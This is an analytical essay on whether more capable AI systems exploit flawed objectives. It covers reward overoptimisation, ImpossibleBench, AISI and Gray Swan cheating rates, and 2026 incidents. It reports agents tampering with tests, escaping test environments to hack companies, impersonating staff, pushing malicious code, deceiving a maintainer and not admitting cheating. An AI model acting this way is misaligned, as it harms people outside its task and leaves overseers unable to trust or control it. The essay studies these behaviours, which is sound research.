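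Carlsmith says that people have argued, if not very rigorously, for the fragility of value, but that he has seen no comparable argument for the "fragility of corrigibility". To make one, someone would have to show that if an AI with one set of motives accepts correction, an AI with slightly different motives and identical behaviour in training would probably seize power. The argument would also have to be consistent with current systems behaving reasonably well in many situations they did not meet in training. The lack of such an argument seems to be a real gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's case. It is much easier to show that an AI's motives will lead to odd behaviour somewhere than to show that they will lead to disaster in the situations it actually meets.

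### How much a filter can bear

Carlsmith concedes two points that his argument leaves out. Developers will want some AIs to pursue results over years, and any restriction on how these AIs do so will make the results harder to achieve. An AI that must obey the law, for example, will find it harder to make money. If it persistently seeks profit, it will then have a reason to look for ways around the restriction, which is the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy again.

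An error rate that is harmless in a classifier can be ruinous in a filter when an AI searches for plans that pass it. Suppose schmonesty lets through one dishonest plan in a hundred, independently for each plan. An AI that comes across one such plan has a 1 per cent chance of accepting it. If it searches 300 profitable but dishonest plans for one it can accept, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent.

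Carlsmith agrees that errors are dangerous when a motive like honesty has to restrain some other goal, but he hopes that following instructions can work differently. If an AI seeks profit only because it was instructed to, a flaw in its motive to follow instructions may weaken its pursuit of profit along with its restraint, making it less useful instead of more dangerous. That is plausible if the motive weakens overall. It is less reassuring if the AI follows the instruction to make money much more reliably than the instruction to stay within the law, which could happen if training scores profits accurately and legality badly.

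He lists other difficulties. An AI will override a restriction that has too little weight when the stakes are high, and a restriction with too much weight may make the AI too cautious to be useful. A more advanced AI might think about the world in new terms, so that its old concept of lying no longer applied. Accepting correction forever may be unnatural for a highly intelligent mind. He also sets aside the possibility that an AI behaves well in training as a deliberate trick, though this worries him a great deal. His reason for optimism applies only to AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power, and wants AI-assisted research to find a way to avoid doing so.

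The best reply available to Yudkowsky and Soares concerns the situations where these motives have to work. They grant that today's AIs may only occasionally meet circumstances radically unlike their training. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, they say a superintelligence would meet them constantly, just because it is more intelligent and has more options. The comparison with photographs of cats would then fail. A classifier of cat pictures has seen many similar ones before, but an AI that could take over has by definition never had the chance before, and nobody can safely give it practice. Yudkowsky was still pessimistic in August 2026, when he said in a debate that he expected the alignment of superhuman AI to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*).

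Carlsmith answers that the change need not be so abrupt. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no chance of taking over, then train and test it at that level before giving it any dangerous options. Some difference between the tests and the real situation would remain, but he sees no proof that it must be enormous. Whether developers could keep to such a schedule depends partly on how fast they are willing to go and on whether the AI can recognise a test, which Christiano says AI systems can already do.

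Højmark and colleagues' experiments give a real example of schmonesty. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and 13 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the job. In a test that scored honesty, it would have looked honest. Its motive differed from honesty in the cases where a safe AI most needs to be honest, when it believes that lying will be rewarded. This doesn't prove that every motive trained into an AI will fail in the same cases, and the model had no training aimed at honesty. But if a real motive and its imitation differ only when nobody is grading, the difference isn't random. Training on graded behaviour cannot reveal it, and the dangerous situations are likely to be the ones that nobody grades.

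## Whether more capable systems exploit their objectives more

According to the maximiser argument, the danger grows with capability. Researchers have now trained and tested enough AI systems to check part of this, but the same rate of cheating can have different causes. Suppose the council's machine leaves the complaints line connected. It may never have thought of disconnecting it, it may have tried but lacked the password, or it may have thought of it and refrained. A more capable machine is less likely to fail in either of the first two ways, but capability alone does not determine how often it refrains.

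A more capable model can therefore be less willing to cheat but better at it. Suppose a weak model tries to cheat in 60 per cent of runs and succeeds in 10 per cent of those attempts, so that it cheats successfully in 6 per cent of runs. A stronger model that tries in only 10 per cent of runs, but succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts, cheats successfully in 9 per cent. These rates don't measure how much harm each success does.

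### Pushing harder on a learned score

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It studies reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Their scores are then used in further training. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then selected answers that a small model scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked how the large model scored the same answers.

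The simplest method is to draw *n* answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. As *n* grew, the large model's score, which counts as the true one here, rose and then fell. It fitted the formula

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the distance between the selected answers and the language model's usual ones. (For this method, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.) The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the improvement wears off. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives the following:

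| Answers drawn | Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at *d* = α/(2β), and with these values the whole gain would be gone after about 24 million draws. In the experiments, the small model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it still held at up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with β log *d* in place of β*d*.

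The experiments by Gao and colleagues are good evidence that optimising a flawed score too hard eventually does damage, but poor evidence that more capable systems do more damage. When they replaced their language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between the true and flawed scores was nearly the same. They had thought a larger model might find the flaws sooner, but they tested only two sizes and could have missed a trend. The size of the reward model, which produces the flawed score, mattered more. With a larger reward model, the true score peaked higher and declined more gently.

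*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so in that respect the weaker systems exploited the objective more. The effect of collecting more human judgements is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law for it.

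### Larger networks in simulated worlds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the capability of the agent itself. They wrote nine flawed objectives for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the video game Riverraid. On each objective they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

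In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled a car that had to join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to join, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and stay there, which avoided slowing the other traffic.

An invented example shows why this scores well. Twenty cars on the motorway have ten kilometres to go. If the car joins them, all 21 travel at 80 kilometres an hour and take 7.5 minutes. If it waits for an hour, the others travel at 100 kilometres an hour and take 6 minutes. While it waits, the average speed is about 95 kilometres an hour, counting the waiting car as zero, which is higher than 80. But the average journey time rises to nearly 9 minutes, because the passenger in the waiting car takes 66 minutes.

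Larger networks did worse by the true score in five of the nine cases. In four of these, performance dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so nobody could have foreseen the drop by extending the trend from smaller ones. The results differed by the kind of flaw in the objective:

| Flaw | Objectives | True score fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right measures, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
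| Different or missing measures | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

That pattern fits the earlier calculations for the recommendation site, where wrong weights usually did less damage than omissions, though nine hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule. In most cases the flawed score and the true one were well correlated, but the larger networks still raised the flawed score at the expense of the true one.

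The count of five is also debatable, because many people would hesitate to call the result of the diabetes simulation exploitation. In that simulation, the "flawed" objective is the patient's health risk, and the true one is the cost of treatment to a patient who is short of money. Larger networks gave safer treatment that used more insulin and cost more.

Pan and colleagues' networks had no earlier training and learned only from the score they were exploiting, so greater capability made them better at finding ways to raise that score. A large language model has usually learned a great deal about what people want before it is given a particular task, and its developers may have trained it not to cheat. Making it more capable can change its tendency to exploit a score as well as its ability to do so.

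### Tests that only a cheat can pass

By 2025, researchers were testing language models that wrote and ran programs. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported that year that models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on its AI research tasks. In one case, a model interfered with the timing on which its score depended.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts such behaviour without judging each case. It alters the automatic tests in programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions or each other. The models are told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. An honest program therefore fails, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats.

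OpenAI's GPT-5 had the following rates. The software repairs come from large real projects, and the exercises are short, self-contained problems.

| Task | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs, one test altered | Strict instructions | 76% |
| Repairs, tests in conflict | Strict instructions | 54% |
| Repairs, tests in conflict | Looser instructions | 66% |
| Repairs, tests in conflict | Option to refer the problem to a person | 9% |
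| Exercises, one test altered | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| Exercises, tests in conflict | Looser instructions | 92% |
| Exercises, tests in conflict | Strict instructions | 1% |

The same model cheated between 1 and 92 per cent of the time, depending on its instructions. The strict instructions told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The looser ones said less about faulty tests but still told it not to modify them. When two models are given different tests, a difference in their cheating rates therefore probably reflects the tests more than the models.

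The option to refer the problem to a person is also relevant to premise 6 (maximiser), because a system that maximised passed tests would never take that option while it could still cheat. With the option available, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

Zhong and colleagues found that the more capable of the eight models generally cheated more on software repairs, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. The benchmark counts only cheats that pass and misses failed attempts, so some of the rise with capability may come from skill alone.

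A chess experiment by Palisade Research is similarly ambiguous. The researchers told models to win against the chess engine Stockfish. In the revised version of the results, as reported by Ward (2026) in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 36 per cent of its runs, and the later o3 did so in 88 per cent. That is a large increase between two generations of OpenAI's models, but none of the models tested could beat Stockfish fairly.

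### The rates in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts at cheating, whether or not they worked. Its tests ask models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set limits, and cheating means going outside those limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not try more often. The institute infers that the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs, with these results:

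| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

The three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart, because with 475 independent runs each, a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be chance. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not stand out in AISI's tests, but Forkast reports that METR detected cheating by it at a higher rate than by any other public model METR had evaluated.

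In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary jobs and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some of the other rates come from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

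| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The models that cheat least in this ranking are among the most capable available to the public, so cheating does not appear to simply rise with capability. The effort developers put into training against cheating seems a likelier explanation. The seven models that cheat least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies had strong reasons to work on the problem after the events of the summer. But capability, developer and release date all vary together here, and nobody outside the companies knows how much effort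 each one made. A clean comparison would hold the training against cheating fixed and vary only capability, much as Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a consistent failure in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated 4 per cent of the time in every scenario.

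Low rates on ordinary jobs may not carry over to other settings. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised hostile actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The test used simulated hacking exercises, with the filters meant to block such actions switched off. The model at the top of Gray Swan's table is a later version than GPT-6 Astra. Newer versions may have improved, or the two tests may measure different tendencies.

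Testers also miss some cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that counts usually depend on human inspection or on another language model, and both can be wrong. He therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect cheating automatically. Zhong and colleagues found that language models acting as monitors caught only 42 to 65 per cent of the cheating on the harder tasks in their study. AISI treats its rates as minimums and says that models often did not admit to cheating when asked. If stronger models hide their cheating better, the measured rate could fall while the real rate stayed the same.

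### Cheating that spreads

Agents that rarely cheat when tested alone may cheat more when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat had passed.

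Catching the first offender did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing. Vaid varied what the agents saw while their abilities stayed the same, so an agent's willingness to cheat can evidently change a great deal during a single project.

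In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports people claiming that a model that cheats in small things will behave worse in large ones. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study of August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If this holds generally, a flawed score in training can do harm well outside the tasks it was meant for, even if the AI is not pursuing the score itself. Developers would also have a strong reason to remove cheating before it affects anything else.

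### From tests to real targets

In July 2026, some of the exploitation reached people outside the tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software and to deceive its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

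The same month, OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand, and that Anthropic agents had also broken into companies from supposedly secure environments. In October, agents in an outside evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated the group's staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

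These events are closer to what the maximiser argument describes than cheating on a programming test is. The agents had limited, fairly dull objectives, and at least some of them harmed or tried to harm strangers because it would help with the task. But an agent that attacks a company to finish one test is not necessarily pursuing a single objective across all its tasks. The incidents fit the argument from long tasks, in which training rewards a system for getting round obstacles, at least as well as they fit the maximiser argument.

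AISI later replayed its incident in simulation to find out what the model had understood. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

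This appears to be an example of premise 4 (indifference) in a working system. The model could say what was wrong with the action when asked directly, but it often took the action anyway. Another explanation is that the model had convinced itself during the task that no real people were involved, and recognised the harm only when asked. That would explain the attacks, but an agent that can always persuade itself that its victims are imaginary is not much safer than one that does not care about them. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

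Newer Claude models behaved better in the replay, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, better training and greater awareness of being tested. Either could also explain any of the low rates in Gray Swan's table.

### How often, and how badly

Most reported misbehaviour by AI agents does little damage. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 unverified complaints that users posted in public. In the site's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an automatic classifier rates 40.7 per cent of them as negligible, 38.1 per cent as minor, 17.1 per cent as significant and 3.4 per cent (121 cases) as severe. Only 6 per cent involve reward hacking in the narrow sense, and far more involve agents doing more than their users asked. People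 seldom post about agents that behave, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave. They may also overstate the severe share, because users are more likely to complain about a deleted database than a wasted minute.

Total harm can rise even as the rate of cheating falls. Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 jobs a week and cheat in 12 per cent of them, causing one unit of harm each time they cheat, for a total of 120 units. A later model cheats in only 1 per cent of jobs, but it does 100,000 jobs a week and causes five units of harm each time it cheats, for a total of 5,000. AISI says that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find cheats that are more damaging and harder to detect.

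The record since 2025 supports premise 2 (extremes), which predicts that more harmful strategies become available as a system's options expand, even if the system is no more willing to cheat. When o3 cheated at chess, it affected only the game. The agents of July 2026 could break into other companies' systems. The published rates do not show that these agents were more willing to cheat than o3, which tampered with most of its games, but the agents had a much wider range of harmful strategies available.

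### Two readings of the year

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe a year of escalating events. In their account, Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" by March, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, and by July they were hacking other companies. They report that groups of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, that some agents sacrificed themselves for others, and that the facts turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. They think the world has moved closer to human extinction.

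They can fairly claim that the events match the broad outline of their argument. Agents given harmless tasks sought access and resources that nobody meant them to have, and their developers did not stop them in time. The events provide less evidence for the book's more distinctive claim, that training leaves an AI with strange goals of its own, because agents that break into a company for the answers to a test are pursuing something their training plainly encouraged.

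A more sceptical reading starts from AISI's finding that attempts at cheating did not increase with capability. On this view, cheating is a fault in training that developers can reduce, and the gap between 62.8 and 0.8 per cent shows by how much. AISI also ran its July tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, so its 10 runs in 122 do not show how often the public versions would do such things. The agents were caught, and people contained AISI's incident within about an hour of discovering it.

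The evidence from 2025 and 2026 contradicts the claim that more capable models are always more inclined to exploit their objectives, and even the 2022 experiments supported it only partly. The sceptics therefore have the better case on willingness, though Yudkowsky and Soares have the better case on how severe the exploitation could be. Their argument requires only that models remain somewhat willing to exploit their objectives when the available strategies become catastrophic, and no company has yet reported a rate of zero. Nobody knows whether a rate as low as 0.8 per cent would hold in those circumstances, because every figure comes from situations in which people could still intervene, and the models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them.
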